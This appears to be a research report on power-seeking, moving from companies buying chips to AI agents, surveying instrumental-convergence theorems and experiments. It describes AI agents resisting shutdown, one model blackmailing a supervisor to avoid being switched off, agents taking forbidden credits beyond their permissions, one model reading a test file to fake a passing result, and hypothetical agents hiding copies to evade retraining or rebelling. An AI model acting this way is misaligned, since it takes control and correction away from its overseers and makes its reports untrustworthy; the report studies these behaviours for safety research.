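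Some companies sell computing capacity to their competitors, which is some evidence against the view that they want it mainly to stay ahead. In October 2025 Google agreed to supply up to a million of its AI chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does well.

The deal also shows how a resource differs from power over others. A chip that Google uses for its own work, like the shipowner's better engines, gives it no control over anyone. When Google rents the chip to a company that can't easily find another supplier, it gains some ability to coerce that company, because it could threaten to raise the price or end the contract. That ability is weaker when the customer has alternatives. Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon and Microsoft, so Google has less power over it than you might expect from the number of chips.

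The public evidence also can't rule out that Zuckerberg enjoys power for its own sake. He owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but has about 61 per cent of the votes, so he bears roughly an eighth of the cost of a mistake and other shareholders can't outvote him. In the model, pleasure worth 0.13 per unit of power would be enough to make him seek more without limit. That doesn't show he feels any such pleasure, and owning an eighth of a company worth more than a trillion dollars gives him a strong reason to be careful.

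The St. Louis Fed found that between 2020 and 2024 the 90th percentile of American firms' cash ratios, weighted by firm size, fell by 14.9 percentage points, while spending on research rose. It suggested that firms had built up some of their earlier cash to pay for innovation, which would make that cash a means they had not yet used. The figures stop before the largest AI spending, and companies generally account for data centres as capital investment rather than research.

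But if companies are now exchanging cash for chips, they are trading a reserve that can buy almost anything for one that loses value quickly and does one kind of work. That makes sense for a company that expects high demand for AI and is unsure only how high. A company that wanted protection against whatever might happen would keep more of the cash.

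## Artificial agents: does usefulness predict how much power they seek?

Many of the chips in those data centres will train and run artificial agents, which are AI systems that plan and act to reach a goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced agents would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Instrumental convergence, as it is now called, is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same things useful. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers the whole list.

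Suppose the shipowner hands her fleet to an artificial agent whose only goal is to deliver grain on time. It can't deliver anything after someone switches it off, and it can deliver more with more ships. It therefore has a reason to stay on and get more ships, even if it enjoys neither. It would have the same reasons if its goal were to deliver coal, or to sink every cargo of grain at sea.

Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known argument about AI risk on this idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where he wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". This is true of power in the broad sense. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. In this report, something promotes an agent's goal if it raises the value the agent can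 expect to achieve.

One objection is that people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and machines have no such history. Carlsmith replied that his argument doesn't depend on machines resembling us, because it doesn't start from human behaviour. He took a stronger version more seriously, which is that nobody was trying to make humans leave power alone as they evolved, whereas engineers can try to build machines that do, and may find it fairly easy.

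In a 2025 version, Carlsmith argued in six steps that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, which want what we want them to want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
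6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth steps. The fifth step holds only if agents want a great deal of power, and an agent that finds power useful might want only a little.

### One way to be off, three ways to be on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the informal argument with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used the framework of reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives each state of the world a number and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other.

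Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three states, A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes, one each, in 24 ways. Shutting down is best in the 6 that assign 4 to being off, and staying on is best in the other 18.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to assign any given list of rewards to the states. Here, staying on is better in 18 of these assignments and shutting down in 6. If some of the rewards are equal, there may be ties, but shutting down is never better in more assignments than staying on.

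The proof works by swapping rewards. If being off has the highest reward in an order, exchanging that reward with A's makes A best, so the agent should stay on. Exchanging it with B's or C's also favours staying on. Every order that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and no two orders share a partner.

Turner and colleagues proved only that staying on gets at least as many votes, and sometimes more. The three-to-one margin comes from a later theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022).

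The 2019 paper also defines a state's power as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect to collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 0.5, and a state that lets the agent choose the best of three outcomes has a power of 0.75.

The path with more power in this sense isn't always the best choice. In one of their examples, one path leads to a power of 0.75 and another to a power of 0.67, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals. The first path keeps more outcomes open, but it is a detour for the other two-thirds of goals.

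The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, that there are finitely many states and that the agent can see which one it is in. Turner and colleagues noted that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, so reward functions needn't all be equally likely. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. In the example, the agent stays on without taking anything from anyone.

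### Agents that learned their goals

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They found that power-seeking depends instead on whether an agent's choices are retargetable, meaning that changing its goal or some other setting can redirect them. A wide range of decision-makers meet this condition, including some that learn as they go.

But developers train agents rather than giving them random goals, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the result still holds after training. They considered the set of all goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, which they called the training-compatible goal set.

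One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so aiming for the coin and aiming for the end led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Suppose that our agent faces its choice between shutdown and A, B or C in a new situation, with states it never visited in training. The training rewards contain no information about these states, so all 24 orders fit the training data equally well. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits, it will avoid shutdown with a probability of at least three-quarters. With $n$ suitable states to settle in, the probability is at least $n/(n+1)$, so with 99 states it is at least 99 per cent. The agent must be able to keep returning to these states, and it must care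 enough about the future for those returns to count.

Krakovna and Kramar listed their simplifying assumptions and hoped that others would relax them. Their result depends mainly on two: that the agent picks at random among the goals consistent with its training, and that it can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Together these mean that training does not constrain what the agent wants in the new situation.

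This seems too strong for most trained systems. A person who has learned not to steal from shops doesn't need separate lessons about stealing from museums. An agent that developers have shut down a thousand times without resistance may treat the next shutdown the same way, even in an unfamiliar building. The CoinRun agent also carried something over to new levels, though it was the wrong thing. So the theorem gives a reason to worry about unfamiliar situations, but the figure of three-quarters depends on how unfamiliar they are.

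### From useful to worth the price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals achieve them. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument depends on this strongest claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the claim don't establish it.

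The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because gaining power means giving up other things. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses himself as an example. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time it would take. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to develop advanced technology.

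Suppose, as in the small example, that each outcome is worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent, with every value equally likely. This time, though, avoiding shutdown has a downside for the agent, perhaps because it uses up resources the agent wanted for other things.

| Cost of avoiding shutdown | Goals that still favour it, with 3 ways to be on | With 99 ways to be on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
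| 0.1 | 65% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 24% |

If there are 99 ways to be on, almost every goal favours staying on when there is no penalty for it. With a penalty of 0.5, slightly more than half of goals favour shutting down. Adding more ways to be on hardly changes this, because no outcome is worth more than 1 and being off is often worth something too. The theorem covers only how many goals favour staying on, not how strongly.

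Some people reply that seeking power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is right about drawbacks such as harming people, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. It is less convincing about time and effort, since a faster, cleverer agent can usually get the same result with less of both.

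Gallow then asked what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

The small example can resolve the apparent contradiction with Turner and colleagues. If the agent stays on but chance decides whether it ends up in A, B or C, only half of goals favour staying on. The share rises to three-quarters only when the agent can choose among the three. So the agent has a reason to survive if survival gives it choices, but otherwise it may not.

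### What would make it catastrophic

Thorstad also uses himself as an example of the gap between the second and third claims. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So we would have to show both that an agent has a use for power and that it cares so little about everything else that it would accept humanity's ruin to get it.

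Misalignment alone doesn't show this. An agent that valued green tea slightly more than we would like would be misaligned, but this would be of little concern. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough. An agent might care far too little about disempowering people, or it might value another goal so highly that achieving it outweighs whatever concern it has.

The usual reasons to expect misalignment are that developers may reward the wrong thing and that agents may learn the wrong lesson. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad thinks such stories apply to systems that follow a hard-coded formula. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

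This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weak evidence about what one would do with the power to act, since a system can know the right answer and still pursue a different goal. Carlsmith's concern was about agents' goals, so better understanding doesn't remove it.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that it supports the wrong step. A theorem about shutdown would help explain why people couldn't just switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to.

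In his second objection, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states that the agent can settle in, there are now 13 possible outcomes, and the best one is in Dreamland for 10 of every 13 possible orderings of the rewards. By the same method of counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland.

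If that is true, the danger is easy to solve. If it isn't, presumably because a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. A defender of the theorem can reply that the outside world contains more variety than a dream about sheep. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was meant to hold without such an assumption.

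Thorstad's third objection concerns the swapping of rewards. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can describe the opposite preference, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of bad preferences we can describe, but doesn't make him more likely to have one.

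This is a strong objection to treating the votes as probabilities, but it doesn't show that training will produce good preferences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce the goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and so would earn high rewards. If that is right, training would favour bad goals, which also have a large number of votes. We can't find out whether it is right by permuting rewards, because the answer depends on how training works in practice.

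### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea in reply to Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. In his framework, the agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. He doesn't assume that it collects rewards over time.

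Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree therefore offers a menu of lotteries, and the agent has more power when the menu is wider. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected value, judged by its own goals.

He represents our ignorance of the agent's goal by imagining that the goal is drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any goal in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes.

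"Wider" can mean several things, and he considers four:

| One position gives more power than another if | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| Its menu contains everything on the other's menu, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Its menu extends beyond the other's in every direction | Will almost surely choose it |
| The first condition holds once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
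| The second condition holds once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

Survival usually satisfies at least the first condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one. Money might satisfy the second, if it improves the agent's chances whatever its goal. Free information never shrinks the menu, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Relabelling lets us compare menus that contain different outcomes, such as a menu of three chances of hospitals and a menu of two chances of reefs.

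An agent that would almost surely choose a position would also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it. But Tarsney proves this only for small enough risks, which could mean one in a billion. Similarly, "more likely" could mean a probability of 50.1 per cent. His results establish the direction of the tendency among random goals but, except in the second row, not its strength.

They also apply only when the two menus can be ranked, which is often impossible. He proves this with an example, shown here with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one in three chance. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a one in two chance, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance.

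| Agent | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of promoting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one disaster, while the agent that is hard to please wants the power to raise the chance of the one success. Ranking either position as more powerful would not predict what both agents do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could always predict what agents do without some information about how they get their goals.

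Most real choices are like this, because nearly every act closes off some possibilities and opens others. The shipowner's agent might have to choose between more ships and better weather forecasts. If all we know is that power is useful to it, we can't say which it will pick.

The prediction improves if near-absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so its menu would contain every possible lottery and be at least as good as any other menu. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively little about agents in a crowded world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky.

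He adds that an agent can have power without taking it from anyone. If friends ordering pizza would all accept any topping that any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly relative when they want different toppings and nobody will give way.

### What the agent already has

Even near-absolute power tempts some agents more than others. Suppose an agent values its present position at $u$, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. It can make a bid for absolute power that succeeds with probability $p$ and brings the worst outcome if it fails. If the agent cares about nothing else, it should try when $p$ is greater than $u$.

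An agent that expects to do well anyway has little reason to gamble on a bid for power. How well it expects to do depends largely on whether its goal is satiable. For example, an agent that runs a paperclip factory and wants to make only 1,000 paperclips might have a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding without such a bid. It should gamble only if the bid is more than 99.9 per cent likely to work.

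The other agent wants as many paperclips as possible and values each as much as the last. Suppose its factory will make a million, while absolute power would let it make $10^{30}$. A million is a lot by ordinary standards but almost nothing compared with $10^{30}$, so the agent should gamble on gaining absolute power even if its chance of success is one in a trillion.

Both agents would find absolute power useful, and both would take it if doing so required no sacrifice. This weakens the hope that modest goals will make agents safe. The satiable agent still has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to make its paperclips, and extra resources might reduce that chance. It therefore has a reason to take those resources from people if it would lose nothing it cares about by doing so.

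But the satiable agent is also easy to restrain. Absolute power would improve its position by at most 0.001, so it will leave people alone if harming them matters to it more than that. The agent with the limitless goal would need to care about people almost as much as about the difference between no paperclips and $10^{30}$. Thorstad's point about other values is therefore much more reassuring for satiable goals than for limitless ones.

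### Unsure of its next task, or afraid of retraining

An artificial agent may also seek power as a reserve. A general-purpose assistant may be asked next for a tax return or a bridge design. If it aims to do future tasks well, it has a reason to keep its options open before the next task is known.

The average used to define power can measure the value of those options. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 once the task arrives. With one option, the agent can expect 0.5. A second adds about 0.17, a third about 0.08 and a tenth about 0.009. If acquiring each option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, the agent stops at nine.

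An agent has much less reason to keep a reserve if its developer promptly supplies tools and computing time for each new task, just as a state does if it has a trustworthy ally. An agent that cares only about its present task has no reason to keep a reserve, even without this help.

An agent might also guard against its developers changing its goals. Suppose finishing the grain deliveries is worth 1,000 to the shipowner's agent, and it estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone will retrain it first and the grain will never arrive. It would give up as much as 50 to prevent this. If it believes the shipowner's promise that another system will finish the deliveries, it would give up nothing, because its goal is for the grain to arrive, no matter who brings it.

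Resisting retraining can also make things worse, as jailing opponents can for a ruler. Suppose the agent hides a copy of itself to carry on if someone retrains the original. Its developers may find out, so the chance of retraining rises to 20 per cent, and in half of those cases they would find the copy as well. The chance that the grain never arrives therefore rises from 5 to 10 per cent. An agent that understood this would not make the copy, though one that expected to escape notice might.

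Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must protect their goals. Gallow found a bias toward protecting them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational. But an agent that is trying to deliver grain, and chooses its plans by whether the grain will arrive, will still treat its own retraining as a risk to the delivery.

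### Agents that like power or dislike it

All of this treats power as a means or a reserve. Tarsney also briefly considers agents that like or dislike power for its own sake. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it, so these feelings needn't change whether agents tend to seek or avoid power overall. They would make any single agent harder to predict, because one with a strong enough aversion would turn down power however useful it was.

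We are rarely that ignorant about agents that people have trained. Developers can reward an agent for handing back access it no longer needs, and this might give it an aversion to power that no theorem about random goals would predict. Training can also accidentally give an agent a desire for power. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to want the keys for their own sake, much as Mill's miser wants money. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

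## What AI systems have done, and which motive fits

The agent that collected keys was a small program playing a maze game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded it for opening chests but not for picking up the keys it needed to open them. In the training mazes, chests outnumbered keys by two to one, so another key was always useful. They then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

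A key gives an agent a very small amount of power, the ability to open a chest. The agent that Langosco and colleagues studied kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful, as Mill's miser does with money. It still opened some chests, and they described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They thought it might have learned this goal because keys gave it something to aim for more often than opened chests did, and because collecting keys and opening chests went together in training. They acknowledged that a different goal might explain the same behaviour.

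The mistake would have been hard to spot during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game to compare an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys. The two behave almost identically in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to fetch keys it can't use.

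In another game, an agent built up something more like an oversized reserve. The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) collects apples in a world with monsters. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. In longer games, an agent trained only on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games had met situations with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games. The extra caution came from too little experience of safety, and Wolfers suspected roughly the same of nations that have recently been attacked.

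### Could power become like the keys?

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued that an AI system could come to value power for its own sake, through a process they called intrinsification. If gaining power repeatedly goes together with completing a task and earning reward, training might lead an agent to value power whether or not the task needs it. They compared this to money, which can activate the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes do. Mill made the same argument about people, who form such associations over a lifetime rather than through a training algorithm.

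The maze game shows that an agent can keep seeking a means after it stops being useful, but learning to want power is harder than learning to want keys. The keys in the game all look alike, while power might be a password in one task, a budget in another and a favour in a third, so the agent would have to learn what these have in common. A language model has probably already learned this from text about people, but that doesn't mean it wants power.

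Thorstad doubts that the result carries over to language models. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they have fewer ways to learn the wrong goal. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it collect keys and ignore the chests, it replied that this would be counterproductive. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments partly support him, since placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. But variety in training helps only if it is the right kind. To prevent an agent from learning to value access for its own sake, developers would need to train it on enough tasks in which extra access is no use.

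CoinRun also gives a reason to be careful when asking what an agent "really" wants, because even in this small program no single goal explained both of its parts. One part chose moves, and the other estimated how well things were going. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent stood against the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the first part took the agent straight through it all 114 times it got there.

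### Taking more than the task needs

Language-model agents can run commands on a computer, so researchers can test whether they take extra resources when offered. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like jobs, such as keeping an online service running on too small a budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which usually broke a rule. In the budget job, for example, the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts let the agent postpone a shutdown or keep hidden notes for later sessions.

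The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Each of the eight conditions changed one thing, and the published rates imply these counts:

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the shortcut is useful but forbidden | 4 |
| The agent is under observation | 6 |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
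| The shortcut is useful and allowed | 17 |
| The shortcut is useless but allowed | 1 |
| The official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence here about motive. In both conditions the agents could take extra resources without breaking a rule, but in one the resources didn't help with the job. Agents that valued resources for their own sake should still have taken them, but these agents almost never did. With numbers this small, a few agents might still have valued resources slightly for their own sake, but usefulness clearly mattered more.

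The jump from 4 to 37 also fits an actor that seeks power as a means, since such an actor has little reason to seek it while a permitted substitute works. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 cases in which the agent clearly took the shortcut to get the job done. In 74 of them, it had tried the official procedure first.

Raising the stakes made no difference, but the official procedure still worked in those conditions, so the agents had an easy alternative. We would learn more from a condition in which the official procedure can't succeed and agents are told that success is critical, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

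Usefulness alone can't explain the differences between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official procedure failed in the budget job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The credits would have been equally useful to both, so training must have given them different values besides finishing the job. This is a very small example of Thorstad's point about other values.

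Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found similarly low rates. They had seven models act as system administrators and used another AI model to look for actions that gained power the task didn't require. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the model had judged harmless, so both may have missed some cases.

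In half of the tasks, the agents learned that someone would terminate them if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. If they had been protecting themselves, the threat should have made them seek more power. The judging model flagged 14 of 700 tasks with no threat and no warning about shortcuts, 7 with only the threat, 15 with only the warning and 15 with both.

The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6. When its pass rate fell to 69 per cent, it went back to fix tasks it had failed earlier and said openly that the threshold was the reason. This looks like self-preservation, but the agent did not need power over anyone, because doing the work was the easiest way to stay on. It might behave differently if work could not save it.

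Some of what looked like power-seeking was probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on the next one without instructions, guessing from its name what it involved. Azarm and colleagues thought the model was hallucinating, though to an observer it would look like an agent expanding its own role. They said its score would have been lower if they had counted hallucinations separately.

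### Staying switched on

Resistance to shutdown is the behaviour that most suggests a survival instinct. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the most comprehensive test of it, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

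The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they explained that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other.

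A team at Google DeepMind then tested whether the resistance needed any further explanation. They gave three models clearer instructions, including how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. The models still didn't resist when the team added that it would wipe them and replace them with a better model, which should have made them resist if they valued their own survival. In another version, the team asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, so it could finish them without preventing the shutdown, and all three models complied every time.

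These results are strong evidence against a robust wish to survive in those models, though they don't rule out a weak one. The models may also have inferred that nobody would really wipe them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the setup was a trick.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. Some think the models were only confused about which instruction took priority, so clearer instructions would solve the problem. Others reply that the models behaved as instrumental convergence predicts, since they had a goal, shutdown would have interfered with it, and some of them avoided shutdown. On this view, an agent that concludes anew in every task that it should stay on is about as dangerous as one that always wants to stay on.

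Which side is right depends on where the agent's goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, whoever writes the prompt can give shutdown priority over it, and in these tests that nearly always worked. If it comes from training and persists from one task to the next, an instruction might not override it. The tests mostly concern goals from the prompt. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise studied goals given in the prompt, and found that four models schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases once they had an explicit long-term goal.

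Thorstad has other reservations about the shutdown test. It was one study of one task, nobody would have been seriously harmed if a model had stayed on, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen. These reservations limit what we can learn from the test about catastrophes. They matter less for motive, because a low-stakes task is a reasonable place to look for a survival instinct.

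An agent may also ignore an order because it doubts that the order is genuine. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent their agents a security alert telling them to abandon their work, with a code from the agents' original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40 per cent, in some cases asking for a signed message. The researchers couldn't send Claude a system message mid-conversation, so the alert looked like something any user might have typed. A human administrator might have refused it too. Such refusals are a problem for anyone who needs to stop an agent quickly, but they are poor evidence that the agent wants to keep running.

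In an experiment with fictional emails, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Its motive is hard to infer, because the emails contained a threat, a secret and a deadline, and the model may have continued the story in the obvious way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose dull office jobs partly to avoid this problem. In 1,680 runs, they found only 11 clear signs that a model suspected a test, although a model could suspect one without mentioning it.

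### Finding out how the scorer works

Agents sometimes try to find out what will earn them a good score. In one task set by Azarm and colleagues, GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test file to see what the tests checked, then faked a result that would satisfy them. The researchers counted this as gaming the tests rather than as power-seeking, but knowing what a scorer checks is a kind of power in the broad sense.

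This looks like power as a means, because GPT-5 mini had a task to pass and looked for the information after the honest way had failed. An actor that holds a reserve would also value such information, since it doesn't know how much it needs, but it would have a reason to look before it started work.

A fairly direct test would be to tell agents exactly how their tests are scored and see whether they still seek access. An agent that enjoyed having access for its own sake would keep seeking it.

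GPT-5 mini could read the file with almost no effort, and when power takes so little effort to gain, even a weak reason to want it is enough to make an actor seek it. Grok 4 Fast never opened the test files, but it also gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, so its clean record may reflect a lack of persistence rather than a dislike of power.

### Goals that an agent can finish

Most of this evidence suggests that agents take power when it helps with a task and they lack a better way to complete it. The obvious remedy is to give them tasks that require less power. This addresses power sought as a means, and it might work because, as the earlier comparison of the two paperclip factories shows, an agent that wants 1,000 paperclips has little to gain from absolute power.

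A small follow-up to the office experiments comes close to testing this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the three jobs with the most shortcuts on the two Gemini models, again with an official procedure that couldn't succeed. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, which let them finish the job by saying it couldn't be done. Just reminding the agents of the policy also reduced the number to 4, so we can't be sure that having a way to stop made the difference.

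Limited goals work less well against the reserve motive, because an agent may still be unsure what will count as success. An agent that has made its 1,000 paperclips may recount them, then try to get a better counting machine. Stating clearly what is enough therefore matters as much as setting a low target.

If an agent values power as an end, limiting its task does not limit how much power it seeks. For example, the key collector kept collecting keys even though it had only a few chests to open.

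### Making agents dislike risk

A different proposal leaves the agent's goals alone and makes it cautious about resources. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that a misaligned agent that dislikes risk would tend to make a deal with people rather than rebel. They described an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer, and trained four models to take on that character.

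One way to represent this attitude is to let $x$ units of resources be worth

$$1 - e^{-x/50}$$

to the agent. This has the same shape as the graded, satiable goal in the earlier model. As far as its choices about resources go, an agent that is risk-averse in this way behaves as if its goal were satiable, even if it wants the resources for something limitless.

Suppose an agent would gain a million units if it rebelled successfully and nothing if it failed. People offer it a safe deal instead.

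| Units in the safe deal | A risk-neutral agent rebels if its chance of success is above | The risk-averse agent rebels if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 63% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 99.8% |

Risk aversion makes a large difference to whether an agent rebels, but only if people offer it a deal worth having. An agent that expects almost nothing from people has little to lose, and would rebel even with a one in ten chance of success.

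The training seems to work reasonably well. The models that Dhoot and colleagues tested had never seen the question format, yet they did about as well as models trained on it. On less familiar questions, they did better in two of the four cases. This shows that developers can train a disposition that carries over to new choices, but not that the disposition would survive in an agent that had picked up a misaligned goal and had a real chance of escaping control.

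Risk aversion can strengthen the reserve motive. The earlier actor with a graded goal was risk-averse about resources, and it held 9 extra units because its ally was unreliable. If we double its risk aversion by replacing the 50 in the formula with 25, it holds 18 extra units. Such an agent would avoid a reckless bid for power, but it might quietly build up spare computing time for emergencies.

If an agent likes power for its own sake, the effect of training it not to gamble with resources depends on what it likes about power. If it likes having resources, the training makes each additional unit less attractive. If it likes being in charge, the training may not affect that desire at all. The training also wouldn't deter an agent that is certain it would win, because that agent isn't taking a gamble.

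### Promises and payments

An agent that keeps power as a reserve against retraining or shutdown might give it up in return for a promise it trusts, as the shipowner's agent delivering grain would. The DeepMind test in which models could finish their problems before shutting down gives some support to this idea, but it removed the conflict between finishing and shutting down, so the models didn't have to trust anyone.

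*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if people can override an agent's goal at any time, the agent has a standing reason to make overriding it slow, expensive or uncertain. A promise not to override the goal doesn't remove this reason, because the agent would have to trust them not to change their minds. Human rulers have learned to worry about promises being broken. Charles Taylor, for example, was promised asylum and is now in prison.

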